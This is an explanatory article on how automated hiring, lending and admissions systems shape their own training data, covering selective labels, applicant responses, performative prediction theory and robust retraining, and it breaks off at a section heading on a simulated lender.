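# How automated hiring, lending and admissions systems change the data they learn from

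## How a selection system shapes its own training data

A selection system is software that scores, ranks, interviews or decides on applicants for a job, a loan or a place at a university, with or without a person making the final decision. Most use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in the records of earlier applicants and uses them to predict outcomes for new ones. Those records are incomplete because a lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to, and an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. Each round of decisions therefore determines part of what the next model can learn. Applicants also adjust to whatever they believe the system rewards, and the decisions alter people's later circumstances.

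### From application to training set

When a woman applies for a personal loan, the lender's software uses facts from her application form and credit record, such as her income, her debts and the length of her credit history. These inputs are her features. The lender wants to predict whether she will repay. That outcome is the label, and nobody knows it when she applies. The model is a formula that estimates the label from the features. It is fitted to earlier borrowers whose features and labels are both on file.

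Suppose the model puts a loan applicant's chance of repaying at 74%. If the lender's threshold is 70%, it lends to her. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) writes the prediction as ŷ = f(x), where x stands for the features, and the decision as D, which equals 1 if ŷ exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise.

Over the following years she repays or defaults. That outcome is her label, and together with her features it makes a complete example that the lender can add to its file. To retrain, the lender fits the model again on the enlarged file, then uses the new model to score the next applicant. If her estimate had been 66%, the lender would have rejected her and kept her form, but it would never have learned whether she would have repaid.

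*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) divides this cycle into five steps. The decision-maker publishes a model, and the population responds to it. The decision-maker then observes the applicants' features, and computes a score for each to compare with the threshold. Finally, it observes outcomes only for those who clear the threshold. Because the population responds before the lender sees any features, a loan application may already reflect what the applicant has heard about how to get a loan.

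*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) treats both the features and the label as imperfect proxies for a characteristic that nobody measures directly. In lending, the characteristic the lender cares about is the applicant's capability to pay back a loan. A credit score can misstate it, and so can the outcome of a single loan, since a reliable borrower may lose her job and default.

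### What the label is in lending, hiring and admissions

Lending has the cleanest label of the three fields. A borrower repays or does not, and the lender's accounts record it.

Employers would most like to predict how well a person will do the job, but they have no single measure of it. The usual stand-ins are a manager's rating and retention, which is whether the person is still there after some months. A rating reflects the manager's own judgement, and retention depends on the employer as much as on the worker. Recruitment platforms often learn from less direct evidence. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, describe platforms that accumulate clicks, applications, messages and hires. Clicks are plentiful but weak evidence, while offers and successful hires are sparse and arrive late. The lack of an application is even harder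 to interpret, because the person may never have seen the advertisement, may not have wanted the job, may have expected a rejection or may have been unsuitable. A system that records all of these people as "no match" is giving them labels that the evidence doesn't support.

In admissions, the label may be the grades that students later earn, which exist only for those the university admitted. Some systems instead use the past decisions of an admissions committee. That label exists for every applicant, but the model learns to imitate the committee rather than to predict who will do well. If the committee sees the model's scores while it deliberates, its decisions will partly reflect those scores, and so will the next set of labels.

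### Three channels of change

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and sorted the loops they found into five types, by the part of the process that the decision affects. For selection systems, these reduce to three channels: some outcomes are never observed, applicants respond to the system, and the decision changes the applicant's prospects.

Under *selective labels*, an outcome such as repayment or job performance is visible only for the applicants whom the system accepted. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) classes this as a missing-data problem and describes two common responses. Accept-only training, which credit analysts call the "known good-bad" approach, fits and tests the next model on accepted applicants as if they were the whole population. Reject inference estimates how rejected applicants would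 have repaid and adds those estimates to the data. The old model's scores determine which outcomes are missing, so the new model has plenty of examples of the people the old one scored well and few or none of the people it rejected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a study of credit scoring, calls the repeated splitting of applicants into accepts and rejects the "acceptance loop". The loop requires both retraining and outcomes whose visibility depends on the decision, so it disappears when the lender also sees the outcomes of applicants it rejected.

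Applicants respond by changing what they submit or by not applying at all. Pagan and colleagues point out that when a college publishes its admission rule, some students will study harder and become better prepared, while others will pay for test coaching that raises only their score. A loan applicant may open several credit lines to look more creditworthy without becoming any more able to repay. A change that also raises the true outcome is usually called improvement, and one that raises only the score is called gaming. Valdrighi and colleagues describe improvement as shifting the mix of features among applicants while leaving the chance of repaying the same for any given set of features. Gaming changes that chance too, so a model fitted to last year's applicants predicts this year's less accurately. Members of a group with low admission rates may also become discouraged and stop applying.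 In the extreme case, nobody from the group applies, and the data no longer include even the unlabelled applications that would have shown the group was missing from the accepted class.

A decision can change an applicant's later data even when the applicant does not act strategically. A borrower who repays a loan gains a better credit score, one who defaults gets a worse one, and a person who was refused has no repayment to show the next lender. As Baumann describes, credit scores affect who receives loans, which influences repayment histories, which affect later credit scores. The decision can also change the outcome used as the training label. A lender may approve a borrower whom its model rates as risky but charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower then defaults, the data show a correct prediction, although the higher rate added to the risk. In *Bridging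 Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue on such grounds that developers should treat a deployed prediction as an intervention and judge it by its effect on outcomes rather than by accuracy alone.

All three channels can operate at once, and in lending they plausibly do. If defaults rise among accepted borrowers after a lender starts using a new model, the cause might be gaming, higher interest rates or a change in who applies, and the lender cannot separate these using repayment data alone.

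### Ten loans

Missing outcomes alone can keep a system's estimate wrong. For example, a bank might lend to a group of applicants only when it estimates their repayment rate to be above 70%. The group's true rate is 80%, so the bank should lend to them. But it has made only 10 loans to the group, and 6 of the borrowers repaid. The bank therefore estimates the rate at 60% and stops lending to the group. Without new loans, it has no new repayment data, so the estimate stays at 60% however often the bank retrains its system.

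The bank can easily end up here by chance. If the true repayment rate is 80%, ten starting loans produce 7 or fewer repayments about 32% of the time, which puts the estimate at or below the 70% threshold. With 100 starting loans, the chance of an estimate that low falls to about 1%. The risk therefore falls mostly on small groups and groups new to a lender.

If all 10 of the first borrowers repay instead, the bank estimates a repayment rate of 100% and lends. If 72 of the next 90 borrowers repay, in line with the true rate, the estimate drops to 82%. The initial estimate was off by 20 points in both cases, but only the overestimate led to the loans that corrected it. The same is true for a group that the bank should refuse, as the last row of the table shows.

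| True repayment rate | First 10 loans | First estimate | Bank's decision | What happens to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 repaid | 60% | Refuse | Stays at 60% |
| 80% | 10 repaid | 100% | Lend | Falls to 82% after 90 more loans |
| 60% | 8 repaid | 80% | Lend | Falls to 70% after 10 more loans, and lending stops |

In that last row, the estimate stays at 70%, ten points too high, because the bank gets no new repayment data once it stops lending. Its decision not to lend is still correct. For an underestimated group, both the estimate and the decision not to lend are wrong. The bank's ordinary accuracy checks will not reveal this, because they compare predictions with outcomes only on loans the bank made, and it made none to this group.

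*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves a general version of the trap. In its setting, one group makes up a tenth of applicants, shares no features with the rest, and has a true expected value above the cutoff by no more than 1/√n, where n is the number of starting examples from that group. A learner that updates only on the applicants it accepts then has a fixed chance of estimating the group's value below the cutoff. If it does, it may never see another outcome from the group, and the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the group shared features with other applicants, their repayments would carry some information about it, and the learner might correct its estimate.

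In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) modelled unprejudiced firms that share all their data on past hires and try to hire the most productive worker. When chance results make a minority group look worse than it is, firms tend to hire from the majority, so they get little new evidence about the minority and the mistake persists. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation, and in their model even a slight imbalance in group sizes frequently produces it.

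Psychologists and economists described the asymmetry in people before it became a concern in software. Diners return to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had one bad meal, so an undeserved bad opinion outlasts an undeserved good one. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, traces the effect's name to a 2001 paper by Denrell and March. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who choose a poorly rated option less often but don't drop it altogether. Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, applied the idea to employers. In his model, positive biases lead to more hiring, which corrects them, while negative biases reduce hiring and so persist. An experimental labour market supported the model's main predictions. Benson and Lepage (2025) studied actual managers and found that early bad experiences with Black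 hires led to particularly large and lasting declines in a manager's later hiring of Black workers. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in human hiring, but indirect evidence about software. Software's only record of a bad experience is its data, and it follows its estimates more strictly than a manager would.

The bank could avoid this by still lending to a few members of the group to learn from the results, a practice known as exploration. It would have to accept losses from the loans that default.

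### How much the systems decide in 2026

How much a system's decisions limit its future training data depends partly on how often people override them. When a recruiter or loan officer occasionally accepts a low-scoring applicant, the system gets outcome data that a strict threshold would have excluded. In the ten-loan example, one branch manager who kept lending to the group on instinct would eventually have exposed the error.

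Hiring tools differ widely in what they do. Zhao and Wei grade automation from A0, for software that extracts or rewrites text, through A1, for scoring and recommending from a fixed pool of candidates, up to A4, for systems that can contact people or carry out other actions themselves. Of the 40 works they coded, 24 are at A1 and only 2 at A4, but they chose the works for variety, so the counts do not measure how common each kind is. They record authority over the hiring decision separately, because a system can grade high on this scale without having that authority. In a field experiment covering 70,884 applications, an A4 system conducted spoken interviews with candidates, but human recruiters evaluated the results and chose whom to hire. None of the 40 works establishes that a system can safely make the final decision alone.

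Employers are automating recruitment ahead of that evidence. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws on evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions in which no person is meaningfully involved. Most of them regarded their tools as support for human decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The employers volunteered and the regulator did not audit them, so the finding cannot give a rate for the whole economy. Automation was most common in the early filtering of candidates, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. Automation at this stage affects the training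 data most, because a candidate who is filtered out leaves no interview notes, manager's rating or retention record.

Upstart, an American company whose consumer lending models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that over 90% of its loans involve no human intervention on its part. The figure covers only loans that borrowers received, so it does not show how many refusals a person reviewed.

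It is often hard to establish whether these systems learn from their own decisions. Zhao and Wei compared what public sources disclose about a set of recruitment systems. For LinkedIn's job-ranking system, they found no account of how the company built its negative examples, the cases that teach a model what a poor match looks like. For several other systems, they found no account of how often the operator refreshes the index of candidates. These gaps are only a rough guide, because refreshing an index differs from retraining a model, and an operator may do either without disclosing it. Many organisations also buy their systems from vendors. Liu and colleagues warn that buyers often cannot rely on a vendor's performance reports, because the vendor usually developed the model for a different population or task. These buyers may not know whether the vendor uses the outcomes of their own hires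 or borrowers to train the next version.

In its letter on 2025, Upstart reported training data of more than 100 million repayment events. It wrote that a broader dataset had improved accuracy everywhere, with a gain over 100 times as large on loans it "didn't previously win". Selective labels would produce this pattern, because the old model would be weakest on borrowers it had not served. But Upstart made the comparison itself, and it may have missed some of those loans because the borrowers chose a competitor, not because its model refused them.

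## Theory: when repeated retraining settles down

In the ten-loan example, the bank's estimate stopped changing because the bank had stopped lending. Retraining can also settle while new outcomes keep arriving. Each new model changes who applies or how they fare, and if those changes shrink from round to round, retraining eventually produces the same model that is already in use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this happens in *Performative Prediction* (2021), and most later theory of retraining starts from their framework.

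Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the question of whether a prediction can stay accurate after it influences the outcome to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that some forecast will still come true after publication, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. If both are percentages, a plot of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal where the two are equal. This proves that such a forecast exists, but not that a forecaster who keeps revising will reach it.

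### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that retraining adjusts, such as the weight on the length of a credit history. The distribution map D assigns each θ a population D(θ), made up of the features and outcomes that result from deploying that model. The operator does not know D and sees only the population that the current model produces. In the basic framework, the same model always produces the same population, whatever models came before it. This is a strong simplification for lending, where credit records accumulate.

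A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts the outcome of one applicant z. The performative risk PR(θ) is the average of ℓ(z; θ) over the applicants in D(θ). Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the population on which the operator will judge them.

Repeated retraining accounts only for the predictions. It takes the population that the last model produced, treats it as fixed and finds the best fit:

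θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over D(θ)

A performatively stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an operator can easily check stability by collecting current data, refitting and seeing whether the new model does any better. There is no such check for optimality, because data gathered under one model do not show what population another would produce.

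### An example with loans

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe a lender. Half of its applicants have long credit histories (X = +1) and half have short ones (X = −1). The lender gives everyone a loan, so no outcomes are missing, but it charges less interest when it expects repayment, and cheaper loans are easier to repay. Its model predicts that an applicant will repay (Y = 1) with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, where μ reflects the difference between the groups that would exist without feedback and ε is the strength of the feedback. The lender measures its loss by squared error.

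The best fit simply matches the repayment rates in the latest data, so θ(next) = μ + εθ. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a lender that starts by charging everyone the same rate (θ = 0) goes through these rounds:

| Model | θ | Predicted repayment, long histories | Actual repayment, long histories | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| Round 1 | 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
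| Round 2 | 0.13 | 63% | 63.9% | 0.2308 |
| Round 3 | 0.139 | 63.9% | 64.2% | 0.2299 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

Each round of retraining removes 70% of the remaining distance to the stable model, which is at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14. The optimal model minimizes the performative risk, 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², and is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

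The optimal model overstates the difference between the two groups. It predicts repayment rates of 75% and 25%, but the actual rates are 67.5% and 32.5%. This exaggeration adds 0.0056 to the squared error. But it also widens the gap in interest rates, which pushes repayment rates further from 50% and makes repayment easier to predict. That reduces the error by 0.0102 compared with the stable model.

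Routine retraining would move the lender away from the optimal model. Refitting on the data that model produces gives θ = 0.175, and on those data the error appears to fall from 0.2250 to 0.2194. Once the lender deploys the new model, interest rates and repayment change again, and the error rises to about 0.227. Further rounds of retraining return θ to 0.143.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges whenever three constants satisfy εβ/γ < 1.

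Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the population can change when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, their populations differ by at most εd. This difference is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one population into the other if each were a pile of earth.

Smoothness, β, limits how strongly a change in the data can affect the fit. Retraining searches for the parameter values where the slope of the average loss is zero, and β limits how fast that slope can change as the data or the parameters change.

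Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A small change to the loss barely moves that point when the curve is steep, but can move it a long way when the curve is nearly flat.

These constants limit how far apart two models can be after retraining. If two models are a distance d apart, their populations differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. With curvature γ, that difference in slope moves the lowest point of the average loss by at most βεd/γ. The two retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original pair. When this ratio is below 1, retraining brings every pair of models closer by at least a fixed factor, which mathematicians call a contraction. A contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining leads to it from any starting model.

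In the loan example, β and γ both equal 2, so the ratio is 0.3, and four rounds are enough to remove 99% of the initial distance. At a ratio of 0.9, the same reduction is guaranteed only after 44 rounds. That is 11 years for a lender that retrains every quarter, and few applicant populations would stay stable for that long.

The theorem assumes that the operator sees outcomes for the whole population, an assumption that Valdrighi and colleagues drop to study selective labels. It also assumes exact fits to unlimited data. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) relaxed this second assumption in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, proving convergence, under the same limit on εβ/γ, for a learner that adjusts its model slightly after each new example. Collecting more examples between releases reduces the number of releases needed, which suits a lender with plenty of data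 and a slow approval process. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also showed that an operator can't avoid the condition by measuring its parameters in different units.

### When the condition fails

Retraining may never settle down if the feedback is too strong. Suppose the model predicts a single number θ and the outcome is 1 + εθ. Under squared error, retraining gives θ(next) = 1 + εθ. If ε = 1, the prediction rises by 1 every round and no stable model exists. If ε = 2, there is a stable model at −1, but a learner that starts at 0 goes to 1, 3, 7 and 15, moving further from −1 each round.

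Repeated retraining may never settle, even with weak feedback, if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a loss of βyθ, an outcome y = εθ, and θ between −1 and 1. For a given y, the loss is linear in θ, so the best fit is at one end of the range unless y is 0. Retraining from any starting point except 0 therefore makes θ alternate between −1 and 1, however small the feedback strength ε is. They give a similar example for a loss with a sharp corner.

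These examples show that retraining can fail outside the condition, but not that it always does. The same researchers simulated credit scoring with records of 18,357 people, letting applicants alter three of ten features to look safer, and tried both full refitting and small gradient steps. None of the feedback strengths they tested met their original condition for gradient steps, yet the gradient-step runs still settled when feedback was weak and diverged when it was strong. The records were real, but the applicants' responses came from a formula, so the simulation tests the mathematics rather than how borrowers behave.

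A stable model also exists beyond the limit, at any finite sensitivity, if the loss is convex and the parameters have a bounded range. There may then be several stable models, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, so the one a lender ends up with can depend on the model it started with.

Finding even one stable point may be impractical. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once εβ/γ slightly exceeds 1, finding a stable point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient solution. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the population responds linearly. An operator could add a penalty on large parameters to increase γ and bring the ratio below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful equilibria.

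### What a stable model can hide

The stable lender predicts that 64.3% of applicants with long histories and 35.7% of those with short ones will repay, and its data match these predictions exactly. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong. But if everyone paid the same interest rate, the repayment rates would be 60% and 40%. The lender's prices account for 8.6 points of the 28.6-point gap, and an analyst couldn't separate that part from the rest using the lender's current data.

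Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that reach the operator give no reason to change the model. A model that would do better once deployed can look worse on those data. When a lender uses the stable model, the optimal model's error on the resulting data is 0.2411, against 0.2296 for the model in use. The optimal model's error would fall to 0.2250 only after the lender deployed it. They distinguish learning, which fits current conditions better, from steering, which moves the population towards outcomes that are easier to predict, and the whole gain in this example comes from steering.

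An operator can detect its own effect by comparing data collected under different models. In the loan example, θ goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.13. The second change is 0.3 times the first, so ε = 0.3, and μ can then be calculated. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves more generally that, when feedback is linear, two retraining steps are enough to calculate the stable model directly. The method requires that the feedback strength stay constant over time and that the model still be changing. A lender whose model has already settled would have to change it on purpose to use the method.

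Stability also guarantees little about accuracy. The stable lender's error of 0.2296 is not much better than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone. But Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak. If the loss is strongly convex, they are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how quickly the loss changes with the data. This result is much more reassuring for a lender whose decisions barely affect repayment than for one whose prices cause defaults.

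Neither model helps the applicants either. Among those with short histories, 40% repay under equal pricing, 35.7% under the stable model and 32.5% under the optimal one. The overall repayment rate is 50% in all three cases, so the lender's predictions become more accurate without any fall in defaults, while the gap between the groups widens. Squared error measures only how far predictions fall from outcomes, regardless of who defaults or whether the lender's interest rate caused the default.

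### Hard cutoffs

An accept-or-reject threshold is a serious problem for the theorem. Its sensitivity condition requires small changes in the model to produce only small changes in the population, but a tiny change in an applicant's score can turn a refusal into a loan.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a cutoff leaves no stable model. It could be adapted to a college that predicts one dropout rate for each year's students and tutors all of them if the prediction is 50% or higher. Suppose every student drops out without tutoring and none do with it. A prediction of 100% leads to tutoring and no dropouts, so the retrained model predicts 0%. The college then cancels the tutoring, everyone drops out, and the next model predicts 100%. The predictions alternate forever and are completely wrong every year.

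Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common in practice. They cite a study of Wisconsin public schools, which gave extra help to students whose predicted probability fell below a cutoff. The study found that graduation rates jumped at that cutoff.

A population can change gradually even when individual outcomes jump. In the tutoring example, the population jumps too because all of the students cross the cutoff at once. If applicants' scores are well spread out, a slight change in the model moves only a few people across the cutoff, so the population changes gradually even though those few have very different outcomes. The value of ε then depends on how many applicants are near the cutoff and how much the decision changes their lives. A lender with many applicants near its threshold could still exceed the limit,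 and it would have to measure the response to find out.

### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo themselves respond by giving up on a single model. Their theorem covers any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss per round eventually becomes at most negligibly higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data has this property if the loss is strongly convex and its slope is bounded. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps, has it for convex losses under similar limits.

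An equally weighted mixture of all the models deployed so far becomes stable. The operator picks one of those models at random for each prediction, and people respond to the prediction they receive. The mixture is perfectly stable if no single fixed model would have a lower loss on the resulting data than the mixture's average loss. After T rounds, the expected shortfall from perfect stability is at most the total regret divided by T. The theorem requires a bounded loss and an algorithm that chooses each model without randomness, but it holds for any distribution map, including those with cutoffs or strong feedback.

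The proof works because no-regret guarantees hold even in the worst case, where an opponent sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to a model is no worse than that opponent. The remaining error comes from chance in who applies, and it averages zero.

In the tutoring example, suppose the college retrains on all past years, weighted equally, instead of only the latest. If its first prediction is 100%, the next ones are 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40% and 50%, and they keep approaching 50%. The mixture is stable in the limit, and Farina and Perdomo show that it is also optimal here. The squared error falls from 1 to about 0.25. But the college now predicts a 50% dropout rate in years when either everyone or no one drops out, which is of little use for planning the tutoring. In other cases the mixture may not be optimal, and Farina and Perdomo point to earlier worst-case examples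 in which stable solutions have the highest possible performative risk.

The approach extends to two features of real lending that the basic framework leaves out. The first is that outcomes, such as credit records, can depend on the whole history of past models. The sequence of deployed models still has the same property in this case, meaning that no fixed model would have done better on average over the data that appeared. The second is that several lenders can shape the same population. If each uses a no-regret algorithm, a joint mixture is stable, whereas earlier results for several learners needed a combined limit on feedback that became harder to satisfy as more learners joined.

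Neither extension means that the latest model, which an operator would normally deploy, has settled. A lender that adopted the mixture would also have to explain why two identical applicants received scores from different models on the same day.

The lender might at least need fewer models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method whose number of deployments grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and only logarithmically with the precision required. The method works for any distribution map, but the loss must be convex. They give a non-convex loss for which no mixture comes close to stability. They also show that if the loss is strongly convex, the parameters have a bounded range and εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture their method finds produces one stable model, so the lender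 would not need to randomise.

### Which signals survive retraining

Hardt returns to a single model and asks what it ends up learning when feedback is strong. He splits the expected outcome into a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and a feedback term proportional to the model's prediction. The coin flip has this form, with μX as the signal and ε as the feedback strength.

Suppose an employer scores two types of sales applicant by expected sales, measured relative to the company average. Without help, type A would sell 1 unit above average and type B would sell 2. Managers give better territories to people with higher scores, which adds twice the score to their sales. The first model wrongly gives type A the higher score. Ordinary retraining sets each new score equal to the latest sales figure. Hardt's version adds a penalty on large scores, which in this example makes each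 new score one fifth of the latest sales figure.

| Round | Type A, no penalty | Type B, no penalty | Type A, penalty | Type B, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 31 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Eventually | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Without the penalty, the early mistake reinforces itself and type A stays ahead permanently. With the penalty, type B overtakes in the third round, and the scores settle in the same 1:2 ratio as the underlying signals. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty has this effect for any strength of positive feedback, as long as the signal is not zero. The operator can get a similar result by rescaling all scores to a fixed overall size after each round.

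Here one model converges, and it recovers the order of the applicants but not the level of their outcomes. Its final scores of 0.33 and 0.67 are a fifth of actual sales. These scores are enough for an employer that only wants a ranking, but a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted chance of default would also need to work out the feedback strength and correct for it.

The ranking depends on feedback being equally strong for everyone. If managers favoured high-scoring type A hires even more, so that their territories added four times the score, type A's score would settle at 1, above type B's 0.67. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and he notes that the stable model may then no longer follow the signal. If managers give one group's scores more weight than another's, retraining can preserve that preference.

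A stable signal is whatever part of the outcome does not depend on the model, so it can include prejudice as well as merit. If prejudiced managers rate some workers harshly whatever the software predicts, retraining will converge on their prejudice as readily as on real skill.

Hardt allows some nonlinear responses, such as a repayment probability whose log-odds change in proportion to the score, but an outcome that jumps at a cutoff generally does not fit his model. He also requires every deployed model to leave the same kinds of applicant in the training data, although their numbers may change. Training only on accepted applicants violates this requirement whenever the cutoff excludes some kinds of applicant completely.

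## Theory: retraining when rejected applicants' outcomes stay unknown

The convergence theorem for repeated retraining does not cover a lender that learns outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. If the lender retrains on those records alone, it fits each new model to a filtered version of D(θ), the population that its last model produced, and the filter changes whenever the model does. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues show that the theorem no longer guarantees convergence under these conditions.

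A hard cutoff can make the training data change abruptly even when the population does not, because a tiny change in θ may add many applicants to the records at once. Retraining may also settle on a model that fits the accepted applicants well and everyone else badly.

### A failure without any feedback

Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with an example in which nobody reacts to the model. In lending terms, 10% of applicants have long credit histories (x = +1), 90% have short ones (x = −1), and all of them would repay. The model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and converts the score θx into a repayment probability, 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts anyone with a score of at least 0, which means a predicted probability of at least 50%. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

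If outcomes are known for every applicant, the average loss is 0.9 ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(−θ)). Raising θ improves predictions for applicants with long histories and worsens them for those with short histories, and there are nine times as many applicants with short histories. The loss therefore rises with θ across the whole range, so retraining gives θ = 0 regardless of the previous model.

Accept-only training moves θ to the opposite end of its range. Under any θ above 0, applicants with short histories have negative scores, so the lender refuses them. The remaining records are all of people with long histories who repaid. The loss on those records, ln(1 + e^(−θ)), keeps falling as θ grows, so a single round of retraining raises θ to B. The table shows the results for B = 3 and a starting θ of 0.1.

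| Model | Predicted repayment, long histories | Predicted repayment, short histories | Loss on accepted applicants | Loss on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data retraining (θ = 0) | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Starting model (θ = 0.1) | 52% | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Accept-only retraining (θ = 3) | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 2.75 |

At θ = 3 the lender turns away 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, yet its predictions look almost perfect in its own records. The two retrained models are B apart, the full width of the allowed range, so a wider range would allow a larger error. This lender has unlimited data, unlike the bank in the ten-loan example, but it still rejects applicants who would have repaid.

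The example is artificial. The model has no intercept, so it cannot predict high repayment for both types at once, and full-data retraining stays at 0 only because θ cannot be negative. A lender that starts at exactly θ = 0 also avoids the problem. Everyone's score is then 0, which meets the cutoff, so the lender accepts everyone, sees all the outcomes and stays at 0. Real credit models have intercepts and usually penalise large weights, and both would limit the error. The proposition rules out a general guarantee for accept-only training, but it doesn't estimate the error for an actual lender.

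### Bounding the missing outcomes

Accept-only training ignores the rejected applicants' forms, which the lender still has. Valdrighi and colleagues propose robust retraining, a method that uses them. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the probability α that she would have repaid. It then chooses the model with the best worst-case performance over the values of α within those bounds.

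The model's expected loss on a rejected applicant is ℓ₀ + αΔ, where α is the probability that she repays, ℓ₀ is the loss if she defaults, and Δ is the extra loss if she repays. This loss is linear in α, so it is always highest at one end of α's range, l or u. Robust retraining replaces that maximum with a slightly larger smooth function, ℓ₀ + ln(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)), which preserves the strong convexity that the original theorem needs. For accepted applicants, robust retraining uses the real outcomes.

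A rejected applicant's repayment probability always lies between 0 and 1. The lender can narrow this range using the repayment rates of similar people it accepted, now or in earlier rounds. This requires a smoothness constant, L_x, which limits how much the repayment probability can change per unit of distance between two applicants' features. Suppose L_x is 0.15 and a rejected applicant is 1 unit away from a group of borrowers who repay 70% of the time. Her probability must be between 55% and 85%. If she is also 2 units from a group with a 50% repayment rate, it must also be between 20% and 80%, which narrows the range to 55% to 80%.

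The approach extends *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023), which bounds unseen outcomes using differences in leniency between decision-makers, such as loan officers. The most lenient decision-maker gives the best lower bound.

In the example with two types of applicant, robust retraining with bounds of 0 and 1 moves θ to about 0.11 instead of to B. This model is much better, but it predicts a 47% chance of repayment for applicants with short histories, so the lender still refuses 90% of its applicants. If the lender knew that at least 12% of those refused would repay, retraining would move θ to exactly 0 and the lender would accept everyone. A nearly correct model can therefore still put most people on the wrong side of a cutoff, and even weak information about rejected applicants can change the decision.

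Valdrighi and colleagues also bound how far robust retraining can end up from the stable model that full data would produce. Let κ be the largest gap that missing outcomes can open, in one round, between the robust update and the full-data update. It shrinks when the lender rejects fewer people, when the bounds are narrower and when the loss curves more sharply. In each round, the full-data update would multiply the distance to the stable model by at most η = εβ/γ, the ratio from the original theorem, and the missing outcomes add at most κ. Over many rounds these additions sum to κ(1 + η + η² + …), so the distance ends up no greater than

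κ/(1 − η)

With κ = 0.1, that limit is 0.14 if η is 0.3 and 1.0 if η is 0.9, so strong feedback magnifies any error from the missing outcomes. The result does not prove that robust retraining converges, and the model could keep moving indefinitely within the limit. The bounds l and u can change abruptly from one applicant to the next, and the worst-case loss is then not smooth enough for the convergence proof to apply.

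### A simulated lender

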